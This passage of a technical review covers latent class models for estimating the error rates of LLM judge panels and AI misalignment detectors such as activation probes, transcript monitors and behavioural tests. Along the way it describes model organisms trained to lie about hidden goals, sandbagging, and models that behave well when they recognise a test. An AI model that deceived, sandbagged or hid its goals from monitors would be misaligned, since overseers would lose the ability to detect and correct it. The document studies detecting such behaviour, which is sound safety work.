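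A prompt can also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different AI model. If Gemini then says it is Qwen, a researcher might label the answer a lie, because Gemini normally identifies itself correctly. But when Gemini was told to stop role-playing and describe itself, it rarely returned to its real identity, although the same instruction almost always worked after a MASK prompt. The prompt "Pretend you are Qwen" did not have the same lasting effect. Smith and colleagues therefore think the original prompt changed the model's belief about its identity, which would make the answer false but honest.

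They consider five workarounds and judge none sufficient alone. One is to detect statements the model believes to be false, whatever its intent. Such statements are easier to produce than strategic deception, but researchers still need to establish what the model believes, and it is unclear whether a line spoken in a role-play counts as a falsehood.

Another approach is to take labels from the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before answering. Smith and colleagues consider this sound for 2025 models because a written plan to deceive is usually unambiguous. However, this method labels a deception as honest if the model does not write it down. A detector that only recognizes talk of deception would therefore score as well as one that recognizes deception itself.

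Researchers can also build model organisms, which are models trained to show a known form of misbehavior. They might train a model on documents that state some fact and then train it to lie about that fact. They would still have to check that the model believes the fact, which is harder when the model hides the belief well.

Realistic tasks are useful for studying deception because a model's actions may contradict its statements. But these tasks also allow more innocent explanations, and the models may not deceive strategically in them at all. The last workaround is to develop detectors on simple cases and hope that they work on strategic deception. They might, but nobody can test this without examples of strategic deception. Smith and colleagues do not think the problem is hopeless, and they recommend ruling out role-play more carefully and studying models that take actions.

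Pepe and Janes's objection is harder to answer for deception than for tuberculosis. A patient either has the bacterium or does not, even if every test is unreliable. Smith and colleagues think that, in the worst case, the evidence may not determine whether a language model's output is strategic deception. It is also unclear whether deception has a single internal cause. Their example is a chess program that often plays a certain kind of attack because its search keeps finding such moves, although no part of the program represents that attack. If deception is similar, detectors that look for an internal signal of deception may find something that only sometimes accompanies it.

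### When detectors agree on the wrong thing

Suppose that three detectors examine 10,000 transcripts, which include the model's written reasoning. Of these, 2,000 are about deception. In 600 of the 2,000, the model writes out a plan to deceive someone and carries it out. In the other 1,400, which include crime fiction and advice about fraud, the model is honest. The remaining 8,000 do not mention deception, but in 400 of them the model deceives someone without writing down a plan. Each detector flags 90% of the transcripts about deception and 5% of the others, whether or not the model is deceptive. Within each of these two groups, the detectors flag transcripts independently of one another.

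| | Latent class estimate | True value for deception |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 20% | 10% |
| Sensitivity of each detector | 90% | 56% |
| Specificity of each detector | 95% | 82% |

The estimates are exactly right for the class "text about deception". Conditional independence holds within the model's two classes, so the fit would stay perfect with ten such detectors or with a second set of transcripts. Labeling the transcripts from the chain of thought would reveal many of the false alarms, but it would put each detector's sensitivity at 90%, because only the 600 written plans would count as deception.

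Adding a perfect deception detector would not correct the estimates either. It would flag 600 of the 2,000 transcripts about deception and 400 of the other 8,000, so the model would estimate its sensitivity at 30% and its specificity at 95%. A developer who trusted the model would conclude that the only one of the four detectors that recognizes deception was the worst.

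## Panels of language-model judges with known answers

Developers often use one large language model to grade or classify the output of another. These LLM judges are cheaper and faster than human reviewers but make mistakes, so developers commonly combine several into a panel. Such panels are well suited to evaluating latent class models because the judges are imperfect tests of the same items, adding a judge costs little, and benchmarks come with known answers. Researchers can fit a latent class model to the votes alone and then check its estimates against the answers, as Pepe and Janes did with the hearing tests.

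A latent class model of a panel can serve two aims, labeling individual items more accurately and estimating each judge's error rates. A method can succeed at the first and fail at the second. For example, the model that ignored shared misses overestimated the sensitivity of two tests by 11 points, yet it labels every pattern of results the same way as a model with the correct dependence would.

### How many votes a panel is worth

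In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Each model judged 1,000 items from each of four data sets. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI it chooses between two hypotheses, and in RewardBench between two chatbot answers. For the first three data sets, 100 people had labelled each item, and Kohli treated the majority label as correct.

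To measure how far the judges' errors overlap, Kohli scored each judge 1 on the items it got wrong and 0 on the rest, and calculated the correlation between every pair of judges. If the average correlation is r, then k judges are worth

k / [1 + (k − 1) r]

independent votes. The formula comes from survey statistics, where it gives the number of independent observations whose average would be as precise. On MNLI, r was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9/4.13, or 2.18 votes. However many judges with the same average correlation joined the panel, it could never be worth more than 1/0.391, or 2.6 votes.

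The other data sets gave 2.0 to 2.5 votes. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used 32 judges on the three data sets with human labels and still found only 2.0 to 2.2 votes. They also showed that the number depends on what the panel is for. When they compared the spread of the judges' votes with the spread of human opinion, instead of scoring votes as right or wrong, the same panels were worth 2.3 to 3.8 people. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.21 in a panel of ten, which makes the panel worth about 3.5 votes. It also reports stronger dependence among the most accurate judges.

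Choosing judges from different developers did little to reduce the correlation between their errors. Each of the three most correlated pairs in Kohli's panel combined judges from different developers, and a panel with one judge per developer was worth only 1.9 independent votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456. Differences in how hard the items were explained little of the correlation, since the average fell to 0.06 when Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items on which people disagreed to a similar degree.

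All nine judges agreed on 319 of the MNLI items and were wrong on 29 of those, or 9%. If their errors had been independent, about 0.02% of unanimous verdicts would have been wrong. An investigator without labels could not have discovered that unanimous verdicts were this unreliable, because calculating the effective number of votes requires knowing which votes were wrong.

### Dawid–Skene against a majority vote

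Kohli then fitted the Dawid–Skene model to the votes alone and compared its labels with those of simpler methods. The last row shows how accurate a majority vote would have been if judges with the same error rates had erred independently:

| Share of items labelled correctly | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Dawid–Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
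| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Majority vote, if independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

The Dawid–Skene model did worse than a majority vote on MNLI and better on AlphaNLI, but the differences, 13 and 8 items in 1,000 respectively, were too small to matter in practice. Kohli attributes the loss on MNLI to correlated judges, which can distort the model's estimates of which judges are accurate. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, often made the same errors as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, and removing it raised the accuracy of the majority vote by 1.3 points. A model that assumes independence would tend to give such a group more weight because its members agree.

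The table doesn't fully support Kohli's conclusion that the problem lies in the judges and that no weighting scheme could extract a third independent vote from them. Giving all the weight to the best judge would close 46% of the gap between the majority vote and the independent prediction on SNLI, 33% on AlphaNLI and 41% on RewardBench. Identifying that judge requires known answers, or correct estimates of the judges' error rates made without them. Kohli's comparison scores only the labels the methods produce, so it doesn't show whether the Dawid–Skene model at least ranked the judges correctly.

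### Modelling dependence between judges

*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) replaces conditional independence with the Ising model from physics. This is the log-linear model described earlier, with an interaction term, or coupling, for every pair of judges. It assumes that these pairwise couplings capture all the dependence between judges and that items are independent of each other.

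In the simpler version, the couplings are the same for items whose true label is yes and items whose true label is no. They then cancel when we compare the two labels, and the log-odds of a yes become a weighted vote:

log-odds = b + Σ c_j y_j,

where y_j is 1 if judge j votes yes and 0 otherwise. The couplings still affect the estimates of the weights c_j, so the model can discount judges who mostly repeat one another. In the fuller version, the couplings depend on the true label, and the log-odds also include a term for each pair of judges. With six judges, the two versions have 28 and 43 unknowns, compared with 13 under independence, and the votes supply 63 free proportions.

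The fuller version matters when the level of agreement among judges helps distinguish positive items from negative ones. Suppose that on negative items most judges vote no, more or less independently. On positive items they follow one another closely, so that nearly all vote yes on 80% of these items and nearly all vote no on the other 20%. Each judge is better than chance, but a model that assumes independence labels that last 20% negative, however many judges there are. If half of all items are positive, it mislabels 10% of all items. The correct model can identify the mislabeled items as positive because the judges are closer to unanimous on them than on truly negative ones. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove this for a model with known parameters, and acknowledge that they have not extended the proof to parameters estimated from data.

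They tested both versions on three tasks: whether a passage answers a question, whether a comment is toxic, and whether a summary is accurate. The six judges included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. An EM algorithm fitted the models to between 1,000 and 3,000 items without using the labels:

| Share of items labelled correctly | Relevance | Toxicity | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 80% | 69% | 60% |
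| Weighted vote, assuming independence | 82% | 72% | 61% |
| Same couplings for both labels | 88% | 77% | 64% |
| Different couplings for each label | 90% | 79% | 68% |

The fuller version scored seven or eight points higher than the weighted vote on every task. This is a substantial improvement, but the comparison leaves out the best single judge. The 68% score is also still modest, because about half of the summaries were accurate.

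The gains are in the accuracy of the labels, which is weak evidence that the estimated error rates are right. In the earlier four-test example, the two explanations that fitted the data equally well give sensitivities that differ by 11 percentage points for two tests, but they label only 2% of people differently, so their labels would be almost equally accurate.

### Separating quality from shared bias

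Judges may also agree because they respond to the same irrelevant feature, such as the length of an answer. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) assumes that every score reflects the true quality of the item and one or more hidden factors of this kind, called confounders. A few judges may also influence each other's scores directly, or appear to because they have a common origin.

Their method starts from the inverse of the covariance matrix of the scores. Under a normal distribution, an entry of this matrix is zero if two judges are unrelated once all the other scores are held fixed. Direct links between particular judges therefore appear as a few isolated entries, while a hidden factor that affects many judges leaves a regular pattern across the whole matrix. CARE splits the matrix into these two parts. What it does next depends on the version:

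- CARE-SVD, designed for numerical scores, takes the strongest pattern in the second part as quality and weights the judges by how strongly they follow it.
- CARE-Tensor, designed for yes-or-no labels and preferences, uses the first part to form three groups of judges that should be independent given quality and the confounder. It then uses three-way moments, much as the three-test formulas do, to estimate how the judges score each combination of the two.

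Both versions of CARE have to identify which hidden factor is quality. Zhao and colleagues assume that quality causes the strongest variation shared by the judges. If the judges all responded more strongly to length than to quality, CARE would mistake length for quality, which is the same problem as naming the hidden class. When the assumption is doubtful, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of items rated by people.

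They tested CARE on 12 benchmarks, using between 11 and 20 small models as judges. On the six with numerical scores, CARE-SVD had the smallest average error every time. The abstract reports a reduction of up to 26.8%, but that is relative to a majority vote. Compared with the best alternative on each benchmark, the reduction was between 3% and 25%. Results on the other six varied more:

| Share of items labelled correctly | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
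|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (preferred answer) | 51.7% | 54.6% | 58.0% | 56.4% |
| CivilComments (toxicity) | 69.1% | 73.5% | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| PKU (better answer) | 70.1% | 55.1% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| PKU (safer answer) | 69.8% | 54.8% | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| SHP (preferred answer) | 62.6% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
| Summarize (better summary) | 60.0% | 70.5% | 69.5% | 81.4% |

CARE-Tensor beat the majority vote and the Dawid–Skene model on all six. CARE-SVD did worse than the majority vote on three of them. An investigator without labels would have to choose between the two versions on theoretical grounds.

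The table also shows that the Dawid–Skene model can fail badly. On the two PKU data sets it scored 15 points below a majority vote and only slightly better than a coin toss, possibly because its two classes matched some feature other than quality. On the safety data, the confounder that CARE found was most strongly related to length, but the correlation was only 0.12, so length can't be the whole explanation. On CivilComments and Summarize, the Dawid–Skene model beat the majority vote by 4 and 10 points. An investigator who has only the votes can't tell whether the model will do better or worse than a majority vote.

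### Biases that every judge shares

A simpler way to improve labels is to keep the independence assumption and estimate fewer parameters. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) does this for ratings on an ordered scale. On a five-point scale, the Dawid–Skene model has 20 error probabilities per judge. AGORA uses five parameters per judge, one for how sharply the judge's ratings rise with quality and four for where the judge places the boundaries between ratings.

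Ahn drew 100 random panels of five judges from ten models and compared the combined scores with human ratings. With 50 items, AGORA's correlation with the human ratings was 0.545 on news summaries, 0.728 on dialogue and 0.450 on translations (0.514, 0.702 and 0.420 for the Dawid–Skene model). With all the items, the advantage shrank to 0.012 or less. AGORA also scores each judge's reliability, but against a quality inferred from the judges themselves. Ahn warns that the result "inherits biases that all judges share" and should not replace human evaluation where the stakes are high.

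In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) state that the hidden variable in their model is the panel's consensus, not the truth. They use it to predict which majority verdicts are wrong, along with evidence that the votes alone don't provide, namely whether the judges' verdicts change when the two answers are shown in the opposite order or the instructions change. In one item from Chatbot Arena, every judge chose the same answer, but people preferred the other. The item still got a high risk score because the verdict was very sensitive to such changes.

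Across five benchmarks, a wrong verdict had a higher risk score than a correct one 70% of the time on average, compared with 65% for a score based on the Dawid–Skene model's own uncertainty. In Chatbot Arena, majority verdicts were wrong 34% of the time overall and 20% of the time in the half with the lowest risk scores. The method is useful for deciding which items a person should review, but it would not detect a bias that persists through every change of order or wording.

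Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, show that judges' votes alone can't narrow down the prevalence if investigators assume nothing about how the judges' errors depend on one another. The data could be explained by positive and negative items producing exactly the same distribution of votes, in which case any prevalence from 0% to 100% fits perfectly, however many judges or items there are. Requiring positive items to receive at least as many yes votes as negative ones doesn't rule out this explanation, because equal numbers satisfy the requirement.

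It is implausible that all the judges are useless, but ruling this out narrows the range only if investigators can set a minimum for how informative the judges are. The models above avoid the problem by restricting the dependence between judges. One allows only pairwise couplings, and the other allows only a few hidden factors. Their estimates are reliable only to the extent that these restrictions are accurate.

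### One judge asked many times

Developers can ask one judge the same question several times instead of assembling a panel. The answers may differ because language models usually choose their words partly at random. By the Rule of Three, three ratings per item would be enough to estimate the judge's error rates if its errors were independent from one rating to the next. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) tested whether the errors are independent, and then compared the estimated error rates with the true ones.

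The study used seven open-weight models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. Each model judged whether 250 candidate answers agreed with a reference answer, judging each one ten times under each of three prompts, one of which left out the reference. The candidate answers came from a standard benchmark and a harder one, both with human labels. This gave 42 combinations of model, prompt and benchmark.

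Repeated ratings of an item were highly correlated, because a judge that misreads an answer once will probably misread it again. On the standard benchmark, the correlation between two ratings of the same item was between 0.50 and 0.93 among items with the same true label. By the formula for panels, ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.1 and 1.8 independent ones. The judges' own difficulty ratings for the items explained at most 35% of this excess variation, and usually much less.

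To allow for the correlation, Zhang and Martinez give each item its own probability of a positive rating. These probabilities follow a Beta distribution around Se for positive items and around 1 − Sp for negative ones, and one extra parameter, ρ, sets their spread. If ρ is zero, all items with the same true label have the same probability and the ratings are independent. If ρ is one, the judge always repeats its first answer on an item.

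A judge with a sensitivity of 90% would almost never reject a positive item ten times out of ten if its ratings were independent. If they were correlated with ρ = 0.8, it would do so for 5.5% of positive items. A model that assumes independence would count these items as negative, much as it did with cases that two tests both missed.

With the extra parameter, four ratings per item do not always determine the four unknowns, even though they give four free proportions. For example, a prevalence of 50%, Se = 90%, Sp = 85% and ρ = 0.50 predict the same counts as a prevalence of 25%, Se = 95%, Sp = 62% and ρ = 0.71. Zhang and Martinez prove that five ratings give a unique answer for almost all parameter values if J is above zero. But as ρ approaches one, the estimates become unreliable regardless of the number of ratings.

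The table shows how often the 95% intervals contained the value calculated from the human labels:

| Model | Benchmark | Prevalence | False-positive rate | Miss rate | Average width, false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent ratings | Standard | 62% | 0% | 24% | 4 points |
| | Hard | 52% | 0% | 0% | 6 points |
| Correlated ratings | Standard | 90% | 90% | 100% | 53 points |
| | Hard | 90% | 57% | 67% | 38 points |

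The independence model underestimated the total error rate, which is the false-positive rate plus the miss rate, in all 42 combinations, typically by 31 points. The new model's typical error was 13 points. Its intervals reflect the uncertainty far better, but those on the standard benchmark contain the true false-positive rate mainly because they are so wide. An interval of 53 points could run from 5% to 58%, and a developer could not tell from that whether the judge was usable.

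Most of the failures on the hard benchmark occurred where J was zero or negative, so that the judge accepted wrong answers at least as often as right ones. Without labels the model has to assume that J is positive, and it can then settle on the mirror solution. Even when J was positive, the results depended on its size:

| True J of the judge | Combinations | Correct ranking of items | Average error in prevalence | Average error in total error rate |
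|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 14 | 48% | 34 points | 62 points |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 5 | 70% | 12 points | 16 points |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 13 | 85% | 5 points | 11 points |
| Above 0.8 | 10 | 96% | 3 points | 10 points |

The third column is the chance that the model gives a truly positive item a higher probability than a truly negative one. For the best judges, the model ranked items very well and estimated the prevalence to within a few points. But its estimates of these judges' error rates were off by an average of 10 points, which is large because a judge with J above 0.8 has false positive and false negative rates that add up to less than 20%.

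Zhang and Martinez found the same contrast in simulations, where they knew the true parameters. The simulated judge had a total error rate of 25% and rated each of 250 items ten times:

| Correlation ρ | Model | Bias in total error rate | Items labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Independent ratings | −8.7 points | 88.1% |
| | Correlated ratings | −1.6 points | 89.7% |
| 0.75 | Independent ratings | −16.8 points | 86.5% |
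| | Correlated ratings | −10.0 points | 86.8% |
| 0.90 | Independent ratings | −21.7 points | 86.4% |
| | Correlated ratings | −18.7 points | 86.3% |

When ρ rises from 0.50 to 0.90, the new model's labelling accuracy falls by about three points, while its estimate of the total error rate falls from nearly right to about a quarter of the true value. Six of the seven real judges had correlations above 0.7 on the standard benchmark with its original prompt. In that range the extra parameter corrects only part of the bias, and simulations with 20 ratings per item gave much the same results as those with ten.

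## Applying the method to detectors of AI misalignment

No published study appears to have used the Hui–Walter model, or the three-test model, to estimate the accuracy of misalignment detectors. The nearest application is the census study by Slote and Lee, who proposed the Hui–Walter model for any machine-learning classifier that runs on unlabelled data. *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* is closer in subject. It looked for contradictions between three language models that had graded another model's arithmetic, but it did not fit a latent class model. Whether the method would work for misalignment depends on how well detectors meet its assumptions, and recent experiments on individual detectors give some evidence about that.

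### Three detectors and two populations

A developer could combine three detectors that work in different ways:

- A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while it processes text. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on about 163,000 transcripts, labelled by whether they contain a statement that the model believes to be false.
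- A transcript monitor is a second language model that reads what the first one wrote and did, and gives it a suspicion score.
- A behavioural test compares a model's answers under different conditions. In a version on the Alignment Science Blog of Anthropic, researchers ask a question neutrally, ask it again under pressure, and have another model judge any answers that conflict.

A threshold turns each score into a yes or a no. One population could mix transcripts from model organisms with transcripts from the unmodified model, so that about half are misaligned. The other could be ordinary deployment traffic, where misalignment is presumably rare. The prevalence of misalignment would then differ widely between the two populations, as the Hui–Walter model requires.

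Probes and monitors both do well on labelled tests. In SHADE-Arena, a benchmark in which some agents are told to pursue a hidden side task, the best probe from Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues scored a step towards the side task higher than an innocent step 98.7% of the time. The best monitor that did not read the agent's reasoning did so 97.7% of the time.

All the detectors must evaluate the same thing. A probe and a monitor evaluate the same transcript, but a behavioural test involves questioning the model again, and a model that lied the first time may answer honestly the second time. The developer could reduce this problem by restarting the model from the same point in the original conversation.

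The method also requires every detector to examine every sampled transcript. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system that uses activation probes, then a model-based reviewer, then an investigative agent. If a reviewer reads only the transcripts that a probe flags, the developer doesn't learn which of the others the reviewer would have flagged. Two detectors in two populations then give only four free proportions, which are too few to estimate the six unknowns. Running all the detectors on a random sample of traffic would provide the missing counts.

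### Equal accuracy and evaluation awareness

The Hui–Walter model also assumes that each detector is as accurate on deployment traffic as on model organisms. But a detector's false-positive rate can change with the data. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, found that a lie detector's false-positive rate could rise to impractical levels when the data it examined differed from its training data. Episode length can also matter. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues had to ask a more specific follow-up question about the long episodes of BashArena, another benchmark, because vaguer questions led to false positives.

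Sensitivity also depends on how the misbehaviour arises. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely their own answers were to be true, and treated a low probability as a sign of deception. This signal ranked a deceptive answer as more suspect than an honest one up to 99% of the time when the prompt requested falsehoods, but at most 89% when deception arose without such a request. It was weaker still for some models with a trained backdoor, which rated their false answers as probably true.

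*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) found that several detectors did much worse on models trained to lie than on models instructed to lie. But the probes in *Telling FIBS* ranked false denials of a hidden goal above honest denials at least 90% of the time for five of eight model organisms, and seven of the eight came from Cooney and colleagues.

In the eighth organism, the probe's accuracy differed sharply between enterprise customers and free users. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues trained this model to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to deny doing so, but to behave normally with free users. When the prompt identified an enterprise customer, the probe flagged 94% of the false denials, with a false-positive rate of 2%. When it identified a free user, the probe flagged only 2% of the denials at the same false-positive rate, which makes J zero.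 The researchers suggest that the model may adopt a different persona for free users, one that "believes" it has no hidden goal. If so, the denials may not be lies, but they are still missed cases for a developer who wants to find hidden goals.

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, could have a similar effect. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses it together with external validity, or whether test results carry over to real use. A model that recognizes a test can behave well until the test is over. If each case is a single transcript, this lowers the number of misaligned cases in the test population, which the Hui–Walter model allows. But the remaining cases come from models that did not notice the test or that researchers trained to misbehave regardless, and these are probably easier to detect than careful misbehaviour by a model that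 can tell a test from real use.

Another problem with the behavioural test is that the two populations may respond to it differently. A model organism may fail because it was trained to misbehave whenever a certain cue appears, while a deployed model with better judgement may recognize the unusual question as a test and pass.

Suppose that a probe and a monitor each have a sensitivity of 90% on model organisms, but only 50% in deployment, and that their errors are unrelated. With unlimited data, the Hui–Walter formulas give:

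| | True value, organisms | True value, deployment | Hui–Walter estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 50% | 5% | 48.7% and 1.3% |
| Sensitivity of each detector | 90% | 50% | 91.1% |
| Specificity of each detector | 95% | 95% | 93.9% |

As in Hui and Walter's tuberculosis data, the sensitivity estimate comes almost entirely from the population with more cases, which here is the organisms. The model assumes that detectors rarely miss anything, so the small number of joint flags in deployment leads to a low estimate of prevalence there. The fit is perfect, and the estimated prevalence among the organisms is close enough to 50% to raise no suspicion.

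Companies that test their monitors on synthetic examples rely on the same assumption. According to *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, OpenAI and Anthropic construct transcripts of harmful actions and check whether their monitors flag them. GovAI points out that the results are informative only if the synthetic attacks resemble real ones.

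With three detectors, the developer can do without the model organisms and apply the three-test formulas to deployment traffic alone. In the example, a third detector with unrelated errors would be enough to recover the true sensitivity of 50%. But a cautious model may leave fewer traces for all three detectors to find, which would make their misses correlated.

### Where detectors could share errors

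Detectors that use different kinds of evidence are more likely to have unrelated errors, and one study gives some support for using a probe alongside a monitor. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues compared two models that denied having the same hidden goal, one falsely and one truthfully. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts were structurally identical, so a monitor would have had no evidence to distinguish them, but the probe could tell the two models apart almost perfectly.

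Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, gives a general limit for monitors that read one transcript. Let TV be the total variation distance between the transcripts that occur with and without the misbehaviour. It is 0 if the two kinds of transcript have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. Xu shows that a monitor's balanced accuracy, the average of Se and Sp, is at most ½ + ½TV. In the notation used here, this means that

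J ≤ TV.

All transcript monitors share this limit, so adding more of them cannot reveal misbehaviour that leaves no trace in the text. Xu's examples include sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. A weak answer may be the model's best effort or sandbagging, and only comparing it with another run can show which.

Monitors may also share errors beyond those the limit makes unavoidable. Xu tested nine language models on a simulated data leak. The monitors averaged 60.9%, a J of about 0.22, where TV was 1 and a 20-line program scored 100%. They stayed at chance when Xu asked them to imagine a second run, but applying the same rule to an actual second run gave 90.0%. This is a good reason to include a behavioural test, which provides a real second run.

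Probes and behavioural tests can still fail together, because many of them look for a conflict between what a model says and what it believes. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) calls a model coherently misaligned if it states its real objective, but its developers intended a different one. A probe for lies finds no conflict in such a model, and the model gives the same answer to a neutral question as it does under pressure. A monitor might detect that the model's actions are harmful, but if no other detector did, a latent class model would probably treat the monitor's correct flags as false alarms.

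A related problem appeared with a model that researchers had trained to underperform at mathematics. The probes ranked its false denials above honest ones only 63% of the time, but 93% of the time when the context included an example of the hidden behaviour. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues conclude that the model did not necessarily believe it had the goal. A behavioural test that relies on the model's own account would probably miss those cases too.

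Detectors can also have common ingredients:

| Shared ingredient | How it could produce shared errors |
|---|---|
| Training data | Detectors trained on the same examples may learn the same accidental cues |
| Labels | If a language model checks the training labels, a probe may learn that model's mistakes, and a related monitor may repeat them |
| Base model | A detector built from the monitored model may inherit its blind spots |
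| Follow-up question | A probe and a behavioural test that both ask "Did you respond truthfully?" may fail on the same misunderstanding |
| Safety filters | Filters may block a monitor's requests about the same dangerous transcripts |

Detectors often share training data because researchers draw on a limited number of public data sets. The training set for *Telling FIBS* includes material from MASK, the honesty benchmark. A team from EleutherAI, a research group, tried hundreds of lie detectors on more than 30 data sets, but variants trained on the same data should not count as independent tests.

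In a study by Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, monitors based on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did worse than the best open-weight monitors because the providers' filters blocked some of the requests. If a developer recorded a blocked request as "not flagged", two unrelated monitors could appear to miss the same cases.

Some detectors start from a copy of the monitored model. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) studied tools of this kind that translate activations into English. In one experiment, the task was to determine whether a hint in the prompt had caused a model's answer. A probe found this information in the activations, but monitors that read the English explanations recovered little of it. Where the conversation itself answered the question, the explanations contained less usable information than the transcript. A detector that reads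 such explanations is therefore not equivalent to a probe, even though both start from activations, and it may miss much of what a transcript monitor misses.

The choice of test cases can also create dependence between detectors. For the hidden-goal experiments, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues kept only the lies that a monitor reading the model's reasoning had flagged, and only the honest denials that it had not flagged. This makes the labels more reliable, but the probe's figure of 94% therefore applies to lies that the monitor had already caught. The probe may do worse on lies that the monitor missed.

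### Cases that every detector misses

The effect of a common blind spot is easy to calculate. Suppose that 10,000 of 100,000 transcripts are misaligned, and that 4,000 of the 10,000 look benign to every detector. Each of three detectors flags 90% of the 6,000 visible cases and 5% of everything else, including the hidden cases. Within each of these groups their errors are unrelated. Rounded to whole transcripts, the results are:

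| Detectors that flag the transcript | Visible cases | Hidden cases | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 4,374 | 1 | 11 | 4,386 |
| Two | 1,458 | 29 | 641 | 2,128 |
| One | 162 | 541 | 12,184 | 12,887 |
| None | 6 | 3,429 | 77,164 | 80,599 |

The developer sees only the totals. The hidden cases have the same pattern of results as benign transcripts, so the model puts them in the same class:

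| | Latent class estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 6% | 10% |
| Sensitivity of each detector | 90% | 56% |
| Specificity of each detector | 95% | 95% |

The true sensitivity is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 5% = 56%. The model nevertheless reproduces the totals exactly, so a goodness-of-fit test, which Slote and Lee suggest for checking conditional independence, could not detect a problem here.

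More data would only narrow the interval around 90%. More detectors with the same blind spot would not help either, because their results would also be independent within the model's two classes. With ten such detectors, the model's estimated probability that a transcript is misaligned when none of them flagged it would fall almost to zero, but the true share among such transcripts would be 4.3%, because the hidden cases make up 4,000 of the 94,000 transcripts that look benign.

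A second population does not reveal the error, even if its share of hidden cases is different. Suppose half the transcripts from a set of model organisms are misaligned, and only 5% of the misaligned ones are hidden. The true sensitivity is then 86% among the organisms and 56% in deployment, so the assumption of equal accuracy is false. But in both populations the detectors flag 90% of the visible cases and 5% of everything else, so the Hui–Walter model would fit perfectly, with a sensitivity of 90% and a prevalence of 47.5% among the organisms and 6% in deployment. A developer who knew which of the organisms' transcripts were misaligned would find that 90% was roughly right for them, and might wrongly take this as support for the deployment estimate.

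Comparing a monitor with human reports has the same weakness. OpenAI has reported that its monitor flagged everything that employees had independently flagged. GovAI replies that this reveals little if employees catch only obvious misbehaviour. In the example, if employees noticed only visible cases, each detector would flag about 90% of what they reported but miss 44% of all misaligned transcripts.

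Adding detectors with different blind spots could reveal that the latent class model is wrong. Suppose that the developer adds one that flags 90% of all misaligned cases, including the hidden ones, and 5% of benign transcripts. Its 3,600 correct flags on hidden cases would be counted as false alarms, so its estimated specificity would be 91.4% rather than 95%. If the developer adds two such detectors with unrelated errors, both will flag about 3,465 of the 94,000 transcripts classified as benign, compared with about 700 under the model. The misfit would be obvious, but the votes alone could not show whether it came from real cases that the older detectors miss or from false alarms that the new detectors share.

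*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) argues that disagreement among judges can prove that at least one of them has made an error, but agreement can never prove that they are right.

### Rare misalignment and shared false alarms

Deployment traffic may contain very few misaligned transcripts. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding trajectories (records of agents' work) over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests by OpenAI staff, and none reached the highest level, which covers behaviour such as coherent scheming. The number of true cases is unknown, but these alert counts suggest that false alarms could easily outnumber real misalignment.

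Suppose that 100 of 100,000 transcripts are misaligned, and that a probe and a monitor each have a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. If their errors are unrelated, they jointly flag 0.9 × 0.9 × 100 = 81 of the misaligned transcripts and 0.01 × 0.01 × 99,900, or about 10, of the benign ones, so a joint flag is good evidence of misalignment.

Now let the correlation between their false positives be 0.1. The probability that both flag a benign transcript becomes

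0.01² + 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.00109,

which gives about 109 benign transcripts instead of 10. This correlation is modest. When one detector raises a false alarm, the other does so 10.9% of the time instead of 1%, and studies of language-model judges found average correlations between errors that were two to four times as high.

To estimate the error rates from this population alone, the developer adds a behavioural test with the same accuracy, whose errors are unrelated to those of the other two. The three-test formulas then give:

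| | Unrelated false alarms | Correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned transcripts that the probe and monitor both flag | 81 | 81 |
| Benign transcripts that they both flag | 10 | 109 |
| True share of these joint flags that are misaligned | 89% | 43% |
| Model's estimate of that share | 89% | 96% |
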